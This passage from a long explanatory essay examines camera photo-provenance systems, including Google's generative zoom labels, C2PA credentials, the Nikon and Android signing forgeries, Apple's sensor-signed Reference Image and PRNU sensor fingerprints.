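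The second photo is of a distant deer at 100x zoom. On the Pixel 10 Pro and Pro XL, a feature that Google launched as Pro Res Zoom takes over at 30x. It runs a diffusion model, a generative network that learns to produce pictures by removing noise. Many text-to-image programs use the same type of model. In August 2025, Allison Johnson reported in The Verge article *The newest Pixels put generative AI right inside the camera* that Google's engineers had cut the running time on the phone from about a minute to four or five seconds.

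At 100x zoom, the model has little image data to work from. If the phone enlarges the middle of the frame from its 5x camera, reaching 100x means a twentyfold enlargement on each side, so the whole picture comes from 1/400 of the frame. Enlarging that crop to the size of the full frame turns each pixel into 400, compared with 16 in the zoom experiment by Masud and colleagues. Google's *See Pixel 10 Pro's new zoom tech in action* explains that the model uses the few shapes and colours available and fills in the rest, "creating a new, much clearer image".

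Android Authority found that Google Photos labels this picture "Edited with AI tools", although the owner only zoomed and pressed the shutter. The label follows IPTC's definitions, which exclude generative AI from computational capture. Isaac Reynolds, the product manager for the Pixel's camera, sees less of a break with older cameras. He told Johnson that generative AI is "just a different algorithm with different artifacts" and that Google had tuned the feature "to just be a picture".

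Those artifacts can be hard to see. Tom's Guide's *I captured these 100x Pro Res Zoom photos* compared a zoomed picture of the moon with a telescope's view. Many of the craters in the zoomed picture looked convincing but were not entirely accurate, and a viewer without the telescope's view would have had no reason to doubt them.

The Pixel saves the enhanced version beside the original, so the owner can compare a doubtful letter on a distant sign with the blur it came from. People who receive only the enhanced file cannot make that comparison. The keys would not show that the two files belong together, since the phone uses each key once. The enhanced file's credential would have to name the original as an ingredient, and Lynch and Hanna do not say whether it does.

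The third photo is a group portrait made with Add Me, a feature for including the photographer. In Domus' *What is a photograph in the age of AI, according to Google* (2024), Michael Specht of Google described using it on an Icelandic glacier. Specht photographed the family and then stepped into the scene, and Specht's wife took a second picture, using an on-screen overlay to line it up with the first. The phone combined the two.

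Everyone in the picture stood on the glacier, but the whole family was never in front of the camera at once. IPTC has a source type that suits this picture, for composites made entirely from captures of real life. Google Photos labels Add Me pictures "Edited with non-AI tools", according to Android Authority. That report covers the wording on the screen, not the source type in the file. Cropped photos get the same label. Panoramas get a more informative one, "Media captured with a camera, multiple images were combined", which would describe the glacier picture well.

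This matters more when a photo is disputed. If two people deny ever having met, an Add Me picture of them side by side could mislead a viewer even though no generative model had altered it, and the label "Edited with non-AI tools" would sound reassuring. A panorama can mislead in a similar way when someone moves between frames, but its label at least indicates that the phone combined several images.

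### One label for all normal processing

Computational capture is the maker's signed statement that a camera produced the picture from a real scene without using any model that the maker counts as generative. Together with the hash, it lets a viewer check whether a camera made the file and whether anyone has changed it since, provided nobody has cheated the signing system.

This value is much less useful for establishing what was in front of the lens. It is the same for a noon photo merged from two frames of a wall, a night photo from which a learned filter has removed a faint scratch, and a street photo in which faulty alignment has given a cyclist two outlines.

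IPTC's definition also depends on the number of frames, not the amount of processing, so a single frame that a phone runs through a powerful learned model would seem to count as plain digital capture. Before the Pixel 10's launch, Android Authority's *Google Photos wants to help you spot deepfakes and AI edits* (2025) found a draft label in the app's code that read "Media captured with a camera without software adjustments". Taken literally, this label would exclude every colour photo from a phone, because demosaicing is a software adjustment.

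The boundary between generative and other AI is even less clear, and the camera's maker decides where to draw it. IPTC's list does not define "generative", and its definition of AI-created media refers to a model "trained on captured content", which would also describe many ordinary noise-reduction networks. On its help page, Google applies "Edited with AI tools" to edits by generative AI "where new pixels are created", but merging a burst also creates pixel values that no frame contained. If Samsung had signed its moon photos as computational capture, a reader could have confirmed the signature and still not have known that the craters came from a model.

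In these labels, "non-AI" means "without generative AI", so a portrait with an artificially blurred background gets "Edited with non-AI tools". Adobe's Lightroom makes a similar distinction. Bray used two of its AI features to select the sky and the subject of a photo, but the credential listed only changes to colour or exposure, cropping and "drawing". Bray thought this was fair, since a skilled person could have made the same selections by hand with more effort.

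The C2PA format could hold more detail. In another photo's credential, Bray found Lightroom's exact settings, including an exposure value of 60 and a sharpness value of 52. A camera could likewise list how many frames it merged, which learned models it ran and which loss functions engineers used to train them. Bray thinks readers need to know who supplied a picture and whether generative AI played a part, and that hardly anyone cares about the camera settings. That seems right for someone scrolling through a news feed, but an examiner trying to decide whether a mark on a wall was real would need to know which filters had run, and the label "computational capture" doesn't identify them.

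### Google's case against "AI" and "not AI"

Google divides media into files that come with verifiable proof of how they were made and files that do not. It could instead have signed only its AI-edited photos, the kind of labelling that many proposed laws require. Lynch and Hanna argue against labelling only those photos, citing research on the "implied truth effect", in which people wrongly believe items without a warning when other items carry one.

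Suppose a feed contains 100 pictures, 60 from cameras and 40 from generators, and half of the generated ones carry an AI label. Of the 80 unlabelled pictures, 20 are generated, so a viewer who takes a missing label to mean "real" will misjudge a quarter of them. Now suppose 10 of the camera photos carry a signed camera credential. The viewer has good grounds to believe that cameras took those 10, but the other 70 unlabelled pictures are slightly more doubtful than before, because 20 of them are still generated.

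The argument is sound, but the benefit grows only as more cameras sign and more of the signatures reach the viewer. In 2025 neither was happening much. Bray struggled to find a single online photo that had gone from camera to publication through ordinary commercial products and still had credentials, mainly because social networks and publishing software routinely strip metadata. Reynolds accepted that people would need "a period of education" before they learned to look for a positive label. Google has been adding to the supply, and its *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* (2026) announced credentials for videos from the Pixel 8, 9 and 10.

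Google's own app does not fully follow the principle. Google Photos adds a credential to any picture edited with its AI tools, but it adds one after an ordinary edit only if the picture already had one. On a still photo from an older phone, a credential is therefore mostly a sign of AI editing, which is the one-sided labelling that Lynch and Hanna criticise. The summaries that viewers see also still sort edits into "AI tools" and "non-AI tools", with a third line, "May have been edited by AI tools", for other companies' apps that don't record which kind of tool they used.

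Google tells users on its help page that Content Credentials do not show whether a photo is real or fake.

### Marking the altered part

A label for the whole file doesn't show which parts of the photo were changed. For example, when Pro Res Zoom detects a person, it enhances everything except the person. A single photo labeled "Edited with AI tools" can therefore contain a face that received only ordinary processing and trees that a generative model has redrawn.

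Each action in a C2PA manifest can carry a field called "changes", which lists the regions of the picture that the action affected. A region can be a rectangle, a circle or a polygon, with its position in pixels or percentages. The July 2026 paper gives the example of a photo from which someone has removed a background tree with generative AI. The manifest records a rectangle 415 pixels wide and 390 high, with its corner 320 pixels across and 85 down, and viewing software can draw a box there. In a 12-megapixel photo the box would cover about 1.3 per cent of the picture, and a viewer interested in a number plate elsewhere could see that the edit had not touched it.

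The paper recommends recording regions whenever a tool changes only part of a file and can identify that part precisely, but a manifest without regions is still valid. Its examples use invented products such as "Fabrikam" and "ExampleGenAI Studio", and it names no camera that marks regions. Lynch and Hanna do not mention the feature in their account of the Pixel, and the summary in Google Photos has no place to show it.

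Region marking would suit an eraser tool better than a camera. A person erasing a tree selects the area, and a polygon of five or six points can describe that area in a few dozen bytes. Zoom and night modes change almost the whole frame, so a polygon around the changes adds nothing to the existing label. The harmful invented detail may be a few strokes in one letter, and the software does not identify which strokes it invented. The authenticity mask that Punnappurath and colleagues proposed suits a camera better because it flags individual pixels.

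For the Pixel's zoom, though, even a rough outline would help. The phone already detects people in the frame so that the generative model doesn't alter them. If the phone also recorded their outlines in the credential, a viewer could tell that the model had not redrawn the face.

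## Forged photos with valid credentials: Nikon in 2025 and Android phones in 2026

The labels in a camera's credentials are useful only if the device signs only the pictures it takes. In 2025 a Nikon camera put a genuine signature on an AI-generated image, and in 2026 Android phones did the same. Neither demonstration involved a stolen key or broken cryptography.

### A Nikon that signed another camera's picture

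Nikon added Content Credentials to its Z6 III camera in a firmware update on 27 August 2025. The new Nikon Authenticity Service, which supplied the certificates, was intended mainly for news organisations and creators whose work has to be trusted. It was officially still in beta, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025).

A week later the photographer Adam Horshack reported a way around it in Nikon Rumors' *Major vulnerability in Nikon’s C2PA feature on the Z6 III* (2025). The camera's multiple-exposure mode blends several exposures into one JPEG, and the first can be a raw file already on the memory card. Horshack owned two Z6 IIIs, only one of which had a certificate. The certified camera accepted a file from the other, blended it and signed the result, which then passed authentication checks.

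That first file was a real photo of a screenshot. In the following weeks Horshack got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner, which entered the camera as data rather than through the lens. The signed picture had a purple tint, which Horshack attributed to a hasty colour conversion, and an online verification tool accepted it.

Phones also make ordinary photos by blending exposures. Anyone who trusts the signature on a merged photo is trusting the device to have merged only frames from its own sensor, which the Z6 III did not ensure.

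Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains that the suspension only stopped Nikon from issuing new certificates. A camera that already had one could keep signing photos until its owner connected it to Nikon's cloud service, which deleted the certificate. Later that month, Nikon emailed registered users that it would invalidate every certificate issued between the service's launch and its suspension.

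Nikon told users that the credentials on their pictures "cannot be used as proof of provenance". The credential on a genuine photo of an event on 30 August now had the same standing as the one on the forged pug image. Other evidence, such as a witness or other frames from the same shoot, could still support the genuine photo. A cut-off date could not have preserved any of the credentials, because the flaw had been in the firmware since the first day.

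Horshack thought Nikon had done everything it could. The service was still disabled a year later, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026).

### A Pixel credential on an AI-generated picture

On 25 August 2026, the security researcher David Buchanan published an AI-generated image whose credential identified it as an unedited photo from Google's Pixel Camera app. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) also links to a YouTube video with the disclosure "Captured with a camera", although no camera had captured it. Buchanan chose the Pixel app because of its Assurance Level 2 rating.

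The private key never left the phone's security chip. But somebody who controls the phone's operating system can make the chip sign any file without having a copy of the key.

The certificate authority's checks on start-up and security updates are meant to exclude such phones. But an attacker who exploits a flaw to take over a running phone changes neither how it started up nor which updates it has, so the phone still passes and Google's servers keep supplying it with certificates.

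Most phone security protects the owner from thieves and malicious apps, but here the attacker is the owner. A forger can buy a phone, take time to compromise it, and use it for any number of pictures. Buchanan reports testing the software flaws on phones older than the Pixel 10, but the argument applies to any Android phone whose credentials depend on the same checks.

Security updates help only partly. Once an update repairs a known flaw, Google can refuse certificates to phones that have not installed it. But when Buchanan wrote, anyone could take over a fully updated Pixel with publicly available software. Governments and forensic companies also collect secret flaws, and Buchanan points out that these are the groups people would least want forging photos. Other attacks exploit the hardware, which updates mostly cannot repair, although one Samsung phone did become resistant to Buchanan's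 hardware method after an update, so makers have some room to make such attacks harder. Buchanan still concludes that nobody can realistically fix the system on Android. That may be too strong for casual forgers, who depend on flaws that Google eventually closes, but it is hard to dispute for well-funded ones.

Buchanan had reported the weaknesses to the companies concerned at least 90 days before publishing. On the day the article appeared, the "Captured with a camera" disclosure disappeared from the video. Buchanan presumed that Google had removed the disclosure by hand, and linked to another forged video instead. Neither Google nor C2PA appears to have commented publicly on the forgery.

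C2PA had anticipated part of the problem in an older document on its security considerations, which describes an attacker who feeds false data to a camera's processor so that the camera signs a fake image. The document treats attacks that bypass the security of other technology, which would include Android's, as out of scope. That is a reasonable division of engineering work, but a newspaper that publishes a forged picture is harmed just as much when the fault is in Android.

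The conformance programme did not catch either weakness, and it may not be designed to. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis by researchers at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and elsewhere, found that certification relies largely on what applicants report about their own products and does not examine source code.

### What the key vouches for

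Both forgeries were possible because signing happens at the end of processing. A phone's security chip receives only a short string of bits from the software, not the picture itself, and nothing in that string shows whether it came from a real photo of a grey wall or an AI-generated image of a pug.

The key therefore signs whatever image the software supplies, so the signature is reliable only if every step between the sensor and the signing is secure. The Nikon's software ran as its engineers had written it, but one function accepted pictures from outside the camera. On the Android phones, the attacker controlled the software itself.

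Signing late is practical because people share the finished JPEG, and a hash of anything earlier would not match it. Signing at the sensor, which Apple introduced in 2026, leaves less software to trust. Shortly before Apple announced it, Buchanan suspected that the easiest attacks on such a system would be optical, such as taking pictures of screens.

### Photographing a screen

A forger can display a generated image on a good monitor, or print it, and photograph it with an ordinary signing camera, without compromising any security. The camera made the file, the file has not changed since, and the picture shows what was in front of the lens, a monitor or a print. The deception is in presenting it as a photo of an event.

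C2PA's security document gives a photo of a television picture as an example of an attack on human assumptions. YouTube calls the practice "air-gapping" and warns that it could lead to synthetic content carrying YouTube's "Captured with a camera" disclosure. YouTube relies on camera makers to detect screens and expects the quality of their methods to vary in the near term.

Sony has built such a check into some of its cameras. When the photographer presses the shutter, the camera records information that helps show whether the subject was three-dimensional or a flat image on a screen, according to Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* page. The photographer can upload the picture and get a report to share with a client or editor. In December 2026 the system covered still photos but not video.

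Distance limits any check of this kind. Suppose a camera judges depth by comparing the views through the left and right halves of its lens, as many autofocus systems do. Points at distances Z₁ and Z₂ then shift by different amounts between the two views, and the difference on the sensor is roughly

f · b · (1/Z₁ − 1/Z₂)

where f is the focal length and b the distance between the centres of the two halves. With a 50 mm lens and a b of 12 mm, a face at 2 metres and a wall at 2.5 metres differ by 0.06 mm, or 12 pixels if each pixel is 5 micrometres wide. Hills at 1 and 2 kilometres differ by 0.0003 mm, less than a tenth of a pixel. To this camera a real range of hills would look as flat as a monitor. Sony may use a better method, but a photo of a painting or a document is flat by any measure, so a photo that fails a depth check is not necessarily a fake.

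Passing the check is more informative because it rules out the easiest trick. It does not rule out a staged scene or a convincing model, and Sony notes that its reports do not verify that claims about what a photo shows are true. The check is also reliable only if nobody has tampered with the camera's software, because the depth information passes through that software before it is signed.

### What revocation can repair

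When somebody misuses a signing key, the certificate authority can revoke the certificate, declaring that nobody should trust it any longer. Revocation has no effect unless the reader's software checks for it, either by asking the authority about one certificate or by downloading a list of all the revoked ones. C2PA permits only the first method and makes even that optional to protect privacy, because a query reveals to the authority which certificate a reader is looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that lists would protect privacy better and that checking should be compulsory.

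Nikon's case shows the effect of leaving revocation checks optional. In September 2025 the available verification tools did not check for revocation by default, and Horshack's forgeries failed only when somebody forced the check. Horshack asked the developers of C2PA's open-source tool to make the check the default. Golaszewski and colleagues, who date the actual revocation to November 2025, later tested an AI image signed by the Nikon in two tools from the conformance programme. Adobe's tool showed the signature as valid and Verifieddit showed it as invalid, but neither indicated the revocation.

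Under C2PA's design, an authority can revoke a certificate without invalidating all the photos that honest photographers took earlier. If a thief steals a camera's key on 10 June, the authority can revoke the certificate from that date, and a photo with a trusted time-stamp of 3 June stays valid. This requires a known date of compromise, which Nikon did not have, and time-stamps that forgers cannot exploit.

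Time-stamps are also weak. Golaszewski and colleagues found that an attacker can replace the time-stamp on a signed file without validators detecting it. *How to Hack Time, With C2PA*, which Buchanan published in October 2026, shows a picture of a lottery ticket with the winning numbers and a valid time-stamp from hours before the draw. The time-stamping service had worked correctly, but C2PA lets a signer leave parts of a file out of the hash, partly because some file formats need it, and Buchanan used this to change the numbers after the draw. None of the verification tools that Buchanan could find flagged the file. Buchanan proposes that the standard list exactly which parts of each format a signer may leave out.

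The same freedom affects untampered phones. The Pixel 10 Pro leaves the photo's location outside the hash, and Golaszewski and colleagues replaced it with a false one, which a validator displayed as normal. C2PA and Google had adopted some of the researchers' earlier suggestions, but version 2.4 of the specification, from April 2026, addressed none of the remaining ones.

If a forger's phone signed 2,000 genuine photos and three fakes with one certificate, revoking it would invalidate all 2,003. A Pixel uses a separate certificate for each photo, so the authority could revoke only the three fakes' certificates, but it would first have to identify them. Finding one fake would not lead to the other two, because nothing in the credentials connects them. The alternative is to revoke every certificate issued to a whole class of phones over some period, as Nikon did, but this would affect far more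 people than Nikon's revocation.

A photographed screen leaves nothing to revoke, since the camera and its key have both worked properly.

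## Apple Reference Image: signing the sensor data

In September 2026 Apple moved the signature from the end of the camera's processing to the start. On 9 September it announced the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max with a new camera mode, Apple Reference Image, in which the main camera's sensor signs the pixel values it has just recorded (Apple, 2026). Code in a test version of iOS 27 had revealed the feature in August, as 9to5Mac reported. Apple's security and camera teams published a paper on the design on 15 September.

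The mode saves a second picture, the reference image, beside the phone's ordinary processed photo in the Photos app. The owner can edit the ordinary photo as usual, but any edit to the reference image breaks its signature.

### Why Apple signs twice

A camera maker can have the sensor sign its own readings or have the phone sign the finished picture. If the sensor signs, software must still turn the readings into a viewable picture, and the resulting pixels no longer match the signature. If the phone signs the finished picture, the signature covers what people see, but an attacker can swap the picture at any point during processing. Apple says an attacker could do this by feeding false pixel data into the connection between the sensor and the processor, or by taking over the operating system, as David Buchanan had done on Android phones three weeks earlier.

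The sensor signs its readings, and Apple's servers check that signature, turn the readings into a picture and sign the picture. The phone's operating system carries the data from the sensor to the servers, but it cannot sign a changed version because it has neither signing key.

Apple also criticizes C2PA more broadly. It says the credentials describe a file's history from some point after capture, so a fault anywhere in the chain of edits can mislead viewers who have no way to notice. It also says they can tie a photo to a public identity. The Nikon and Android forgeries support the first criticism. The second applies much more to the Leica M11-P, which writes its serial number into the credential, than to the Pixel 10, which uses a new key for every photo.

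### Making the negative

The owner turns the feature on in Settings and then selects it in the Camera app. The sensor restarts using secure boot, which runs only software the maker has approved. In this state, it signs the pixel data immediately after capture, and its own firmware cannot change the data. Someone who controls the phone can still delete or withhold the data, but changing even one pixel makes the signature invalid.

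The signing key never leaves the sensor. Sam Gregory of the human rights organisation WITNESS, whom Apple briefed before the launch, writes in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (2026) that each sensor generates its own key on the factory line and that Apple certifies only the public half.

The Secure Enclave, the iPhone's security processor, signs the few facts about a photo that come from outside the sensor, including the focal length, the exposure settings and the boundaries of any digital zoom. Apple points out that these cannot alter the pixel values, but they may still affect what a viewer sees. If a compromised phone passed the Secure Enclave a false zoom boundary, the finished picture might leave out a person at the edge of the frame, though it could not add one.

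The factory also records which sensor and which Secure Enclave are in each phone, so that the servers can check the pairing later. Without this check, a forger might combine genuine pixels from one phone with settings signed by another. Nikon's trouble in 2025 began when a camera accepted a picture from a different camera.

The phone saves all this as a DNG, a common format for raw files, and links it to the ordinary photo. Apple calls the file a "secure digital negative". The owner can keep it on the phone indefinitely and can share it undeveloped.

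In a talk for app developers, Apple calls its ordinary photo a "multi-frame fused image". The reference image probably comes from one exposure, because the sensor signs its data before any software could merge frames, and the processing steps that Apple names for its servers do not include merging. Apple introduces those steps with the word "including", so the list may be incomplete, and the servers could in principle receive several signed frames and combine them.

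If the reference image is a single exposure, it would be noisier than the merged photo. In the earlier example of the grey wall, averaging nine frames cut the random error in a pixel from 6 brightness levels to 2, while the reference image's error would stay at 6. But the reference image would show one moment, so a badly aligned frame could not give a cyclist a second outline. The two pictures in the Photos app might therefore differ slightly wherever something moved, even without editing.

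### Time bounds

Each photo carries a lower and an upper bound on its capture time, both from Apple's time-stamp service rather than the phone's clock, and Apple guarantees that the photo was taken between them. The phone requests a signed token from the service every 15 minutes on average worldwide, depending on the network, and keeps the latest one for the lower bound. After the photo is taken, the phone requests another token for the upper bound.

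The lower bound on the capture time comes from a token from Apple, which the sensor signs together with the pixels. Nobody could have held that token before Apple issued it, so the signature must be later than the token. The upper bound is an ordinary time-stamp like those in C2PA credentials. This time-stamp does not exist yet at the moment of capture, so the sensor's signature cannot include it. Gregory describes the phone adding it shortly afterwards.

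If tokens arrived exactly every 15 minutes, the lower bound on a photo's capture time would be seven and a half minutes too early on average. With irregular intervals the average is higher, because more photos fall into the long gaps. A dishonest owner can block new tokens, which makes the lower bound earlier, or keep the phone offline after taking the photo, which makes the upper bound later. Either widens the window, but the true time stays inside it.

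A wide time window may be useless. Suppose a photographer loses the signal at 9:00, takes a picture at 11:30 and reconnects at 18:00. The picture's window is nine hours long, so a reader cannot tell whether it was taken before or after a clash at noon. If the servers cannot verify the lower bound, Apple substitutes 31 March 2026, because the feature did not exist before then. A photo taken and stamped in December would then have a window of more than eight months.

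The Pixel 10's protected clock gives a single time, which is more convenient than Apple's bounds, but Apple's bounds are harder to abuse. Buchanan's forged lottery ticket had a valid time-stamp from before the draw only because C2PA lets a signer leave parts of a file out of the hash. Apple's sensor signs every pixel, so the same trick should fail. A reference image of a winning ticket with an upper bound before the draw would therefore be strong evidence.

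### Developing it on Apple's servers

The negative becomes a picture only if the owner asks for it. The phone then uploads the file to Private Cloud Compute, a server system Apple built for its AI features and designed so that even Apple cannot see the data it processes.

TechSpot's *Apple details how the iPhone 18 Pro can cryptographically prove a photo* (2026) explains that the servers check the signatures from the sensor and the Secure Enclave, and confirm that both parts belong to the same phone and that the software handling the image is approved. A neural network then scores how closely the data resemble what Apple's sensors physically produce. The servers demosaic the image, apply tone mapping and compress the result to a JPEG only after these checks. Apple's signing service then signs the JPEG.

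On launch day, the developer Michael Tsai wrote in *iPhone 18 Pro and iPhone 18 Pro Max* (2026) that the reason for uploading anything was unclear. Apple's paper explained six days later that nobody can subvert the processing on the servers by compromising the phone. An owner who has taken over a phone can interfere with anything its main processor does, and developing a raw image takes far more computing than a sensor or a small security chip is built for. The drawbacks are that the photo has to leave the phone, though encrypted, and that the owner needs a connection to see it.

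The final signature combines RSA-3072, a long-established method that a large quantum computer could break, with ML-DSA-87, a newer method designed to resist such computers. A forger would have to break both. This matters more for photographs than for most signed data, because people may still dispute a picture decades after it was taken. If the signature used only RSA, someone with a large quantum computer in 2045 could sign a fake that appeared to date from 2026.

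Apple says that experts can verify the development by examining the software that does it. A tamper-proof public log lists every version that Apple puts into use. Outside researchers have found such checking harder than this suggests. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the iPhone's side of Private Cloud Compute and found most of the specifications public. But Apple had stripped out the function names that make a compiled program easier to follow, and it did not provide reproducible builds, which let outsiders check that published source code compiles to exactly the program that runs. Their study dealt with the system's language models and came out four months before the photo feature. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) also describes a flaw in the system that earned its finder $150,000.

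### One photo in two versions

Suppose a shopkeeper in Chicago photographs the back of the shop after a burglary, and the photo shows a ladder leaning against the wall under an open window. The shopkeeper's insurance does not cover thefts made easy by a ladder left outside, so the shopkeeper wants to remove the ladder from the photo.

| Time | What happens | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| 13:58 | The phone receives a routine time token | Apple's time-stamp service |
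| 14:07 | The sensor records the wall, the window and the ladder | The sensor signs the pixels and the 13:58 token; the Secure Enclave signs the zoom and exposure settings |
| 14:08 | The phone requests a second token | Apple's time-stamp service |
| 14:30 | The shopkeeper erases the ladder from the ordinary photo, and software fills the gap with brickwork | Nobody |
| 20:00 | The shopkeeper uploads the negative, and the servers develop it | Apple's signing service |

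The ordinary photo now shows a bare wall, while the reference image shows the ladder and records that it was photographed between 13:58 and 14:08. Anyone with both can compare them to see what is missing. The 14:30 edit does not change the negative, because the negative was already finished.

An insurer who receives only the edited photo learns nothing from Apple's system. The photo of the bare wall has no signature, but almost no photos do, and a shopkeeper with something to hide would not develop the negative. The insurer can ask for the reference image, but a claimant who owns an iPhone 18 Pro and can't produce one can simply answer that the mode was off.

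The signature covers only the reference image, not the ordinary photo, so a person has to compare the two. A difference as large as a ladder is easier to spot than one altered letter on a number plate, but the reference image makes it possible to check the letter. If the plate is far away, the reference image would probably show only a smudge, which at least would not identify the wrong car.

The small network that Masud and colleagues proposed storing in a photo's metadata only estimates the picture as it was before a generative step. Apple keeps the sensor readings themselves, but a 12-megapixel mosaic at 12 bits per pixel takes 18 MB before compression, a hundred times as much as the 180 KB network.

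### What "semantic authenticity" covers

Apple sets three requirements for a system of this kind and believes that no other product on sale meets them:

- Semantic authenticity: the reference image must faithfully show what the sensor captured, and the public must be able to verify every step from the raw pixels to the picture.
- Resilience to compromise: tampering with the sensor, common cryptographic attacks or a takeover of the phone's software must not undermine authenticity, and Apple must be able to revoke any fraudulent image that gets through.
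- Privacy preservation: an outsider must not be able to tell whether two reference images came from the same phone, and neither Apple nor anyone else may see the contents.

The name of the first requirement is broader than its definition. Apple writes that a user should be able to trust that the picture "corresponds to the scene that was actually photographed", but the definition covers only what the sensor records, and a sensor records a monitor as faithfully as a street. Developers on Hacker News and Reddit soon objected that someone could photograph a screen, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026). Gregory considers the design the most reliable yet for making sure that a photo shows reality, but also describes it more exactly as a defence of "the photons that crossed the sensor".

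Developing the negative also involves choices. Demosaicing estimates most of the colour values, and tone mapping sets how dark a shadow looks. Two versions of Apple's raw software rendered the crayons in one Canon file quite differently. Apple's servers apply one of many possible treatments. Public inspection can establish which one they apply and that it contains no generative step, but that doesn't make it the only correct treatment.

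Because it is processed so little, a reference image is likely to look duller than an ordinary iPhone photo. A street at night might be bright and clean in the ordinary photo and dark and grainy in the reference image. Both would be accurate by the standards of the software that made them, and a viewer used to phone photos might well trust the bright one more. But the grainy one is more useful to an examiner who wants to know whether a faint scratch on a wall was there, because it hasn't been through a noise filter tuned for looks, which could have smoothed the scratch away.

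### Fraud scores and revocation

Apple assumes that somebody will eventually defeat the hardware, perhaps by extracting a key from a sensor. As a second defence, a neural network on the servers gives every image a confidence score. Apple keeps the model's workings private, which Gregory finds defensible because forgers could practise against a published model. However, the secrecy also prevents outsiders from measuring how often the model is wrong. If it gave a low score to one in 100,000 genuine photos and owners developed ten million, 100 genuine photos would receive low scores.

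Apple also tracks each sensor's scores over time and can revoke all of that sensor's images if the scores drift too far from what the hardware should produce. This can catch fakes that are hard to detect one at a time. Suppose the scores of genuine photos vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and a certain way of faking sensor data lowers the score by 0.5. One fake is hard to distinguish from normal variation, but the average score of 100 fakes has a standard deviation of 1/√100 = 0.1, so a shift of 0.5 is easy to detect.

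A careful forger would make fewer than 100 fakes. Three fakes among 2,000 genuine photos from the same phone would lower the average by less than 0.001, and the average normally varies by about 0.02. A running score would therefore catch a forgery business but miss a person who needs one convincing picture, unless that picture's own score revealed the forgery.

Apple can revoke a single photo or every photo from one sensor without needing to see the pictures. This is an improvement on the Pixel, whose credentials don't let anyone trace one discovered fake to others made on the same phone. This ability also implies that Apple keeps some record connecting images with sensors. The test version of iOS 27 indicated that Apple would receive certain sensor information and metadata, but not the photo itself.

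Revoking a whole sensor can hurt people who did nothing wrong. A phone may have had an earlier owner, or the police may have seized a journalist's phone and tampered with it. According to the text in the test version, Apple might withdraw earlier authentications if somebody compromised the sensor. Apple could use the time bounds to exempt every photo with an upper bound before the seizure, if it knew the date.

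Apple is better placed than C2PA to make viewing software check for revocation, because for now only iOS 27, iPadOS 27 and macOS 27 can display a reference image, and Apple makes all three.

### Anonymity

A photographer in a dangerous place does not have to attach a name or a personal certificate to a reference image. All reference images carry the same Apple signature, and the time-stamp requests travel by Oblivious HTTP, which relays them so that the time service never receives the phone's internet address. Gregory particularly credits Apple for this and for leaving location out of the verification. WITNESS and the Guardian Project began building capture apps for human rights work about fifteen years ago, after people had dismissed real footage from places such as Syria as fake. They tried to interest Apple in a similar mode around 2016.

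The guarantee has some weak spots. The pixels may carry the sensor's noise fingerprint, which light processing tends to preserve. Unless the servers remove it, two images that can't be linked by their signatures may be linkable by their noise. The undeveloped negative reveals more, because it contains signatures specific to the phone. A photographer who gives negatives to an independent expert, so that someone other than Apple can develop them, presumably also reveals which ones came from the same phone.

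Developers quoted by InfoQ objected that the anonymity depends on Apple's cloud. It does, but the Pixel's anonymity likewise depends on Google's certificate authority not logging who requested which certificate.

### One company at every step

A reader of a C2PA credential may have to trust a camera maker, a newspaper's editing software and several certificate authorities. With a reference image, the reader trusts only Apple, which designs the sensor, certifies its key, issues the time tokens, runs the servers, signs the picture, decides what to revoke and supplies the software that displays the result. If an insider or a government gained access to Apple's signing service, false images would carry the same signature as real ones, and outsiders would have no sensor signature to check unless someone had kept the negative.

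Apple could have used C2PA for the last step by wrapping the developed JPEG in a Content Credential, but it did not. News organisations whose systems are built around C2PA need a separate way to handle reference images, and readers with Android phones cannot check them at all. Gregory says Apple has promised viewers for other companies' devices. The signed JPEG also cannot record later edits. Cropping a reference image breaks its signature, whereas a C2PA editor would add a new manifest that names the uncropped picture as its parent.

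Gregory has ties to both camps, having helped write C2PA's guiding principles and its analysis of possible harms. *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* welcomes Apple's system as "a serious piece of engineering" but notes that it leaves some questions open. One is whether Apple's fraud model checks for photographed screens, as makers of specialist capture apps have done for some time. Apple's paper does not specify.

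### Where the mode stops

The mode works only with the main camera of the two Pro models, the cheaper of which costs $1,199. It does not work with the ultra-wide camera or the 8x telephoto camera, which takes most of the long zoom shots in which phones are most likely to invent detail.

The photographer also has to choose the mode before taking the picture. Google's Pixel signs every JPEG from its camera app by default, so an owner who photographs an accident gets a credential automatically. An iPhone owner who photographs it in the ordinary mode has no signed negative and cannot create one afterwards.

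Apple keeps an undeveloped negative for as long as the owner wants. Once the servers have made the reference image, though, the phone moves the negative to the deleted photos and permanently removes it after 30 days. After that, only Apple's version of the picture is left, and nobody can develop the sensor data again with other software to find out whether a dark patch was a shadow or a stain. Owners who expect a dispute have to recover the negative within those 30 days.

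## Matching a photo to a phone by its sensor noise

Most photos in circulation have no signature, but they may still carry the sensor fingerprint, called photo response non-uniformity or PRNU. Manufacturing flaws make some pixels read slightly too high and others slightly too low, and each pixel errs the same way in every picture. Examiners use the fingerprint to link photos to devices, and they also look for areas where it is missing, which may mean somebody pasted something in. Iuliani, Fontani and Piva (2020), in *A leak in PRNU based source identification. Questioning fingerprint uniqueness*, cite its use in a 2011 federal prosecution in Alabama. They also name two programs that police forces use, one from the Netherlands Forensic Institute and one from Amped Software, where Fontani works.

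### From noise to a score

The examiner starts with reference pictures from the suspect's phone, ideally of a blank, evenly lit surface. Software makes a smoothed copy D of each picture I, and the examiner subtracts the copy from the picture to get the noise residual:

R = I − D

Most of the residual is random and changes from picture to picture. The fingerprint is the part that recurs, and it grows with the light. A pixel that is 1 per cent too sensitive reads 1 level too high at a brightness of 100 and 2 levels too high at 200. The estimate therefore gives more weight to bright pictures. In the form used by Loison, Bammey and colleagues (2026), in *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones*, the fingerprint K at each pixel is

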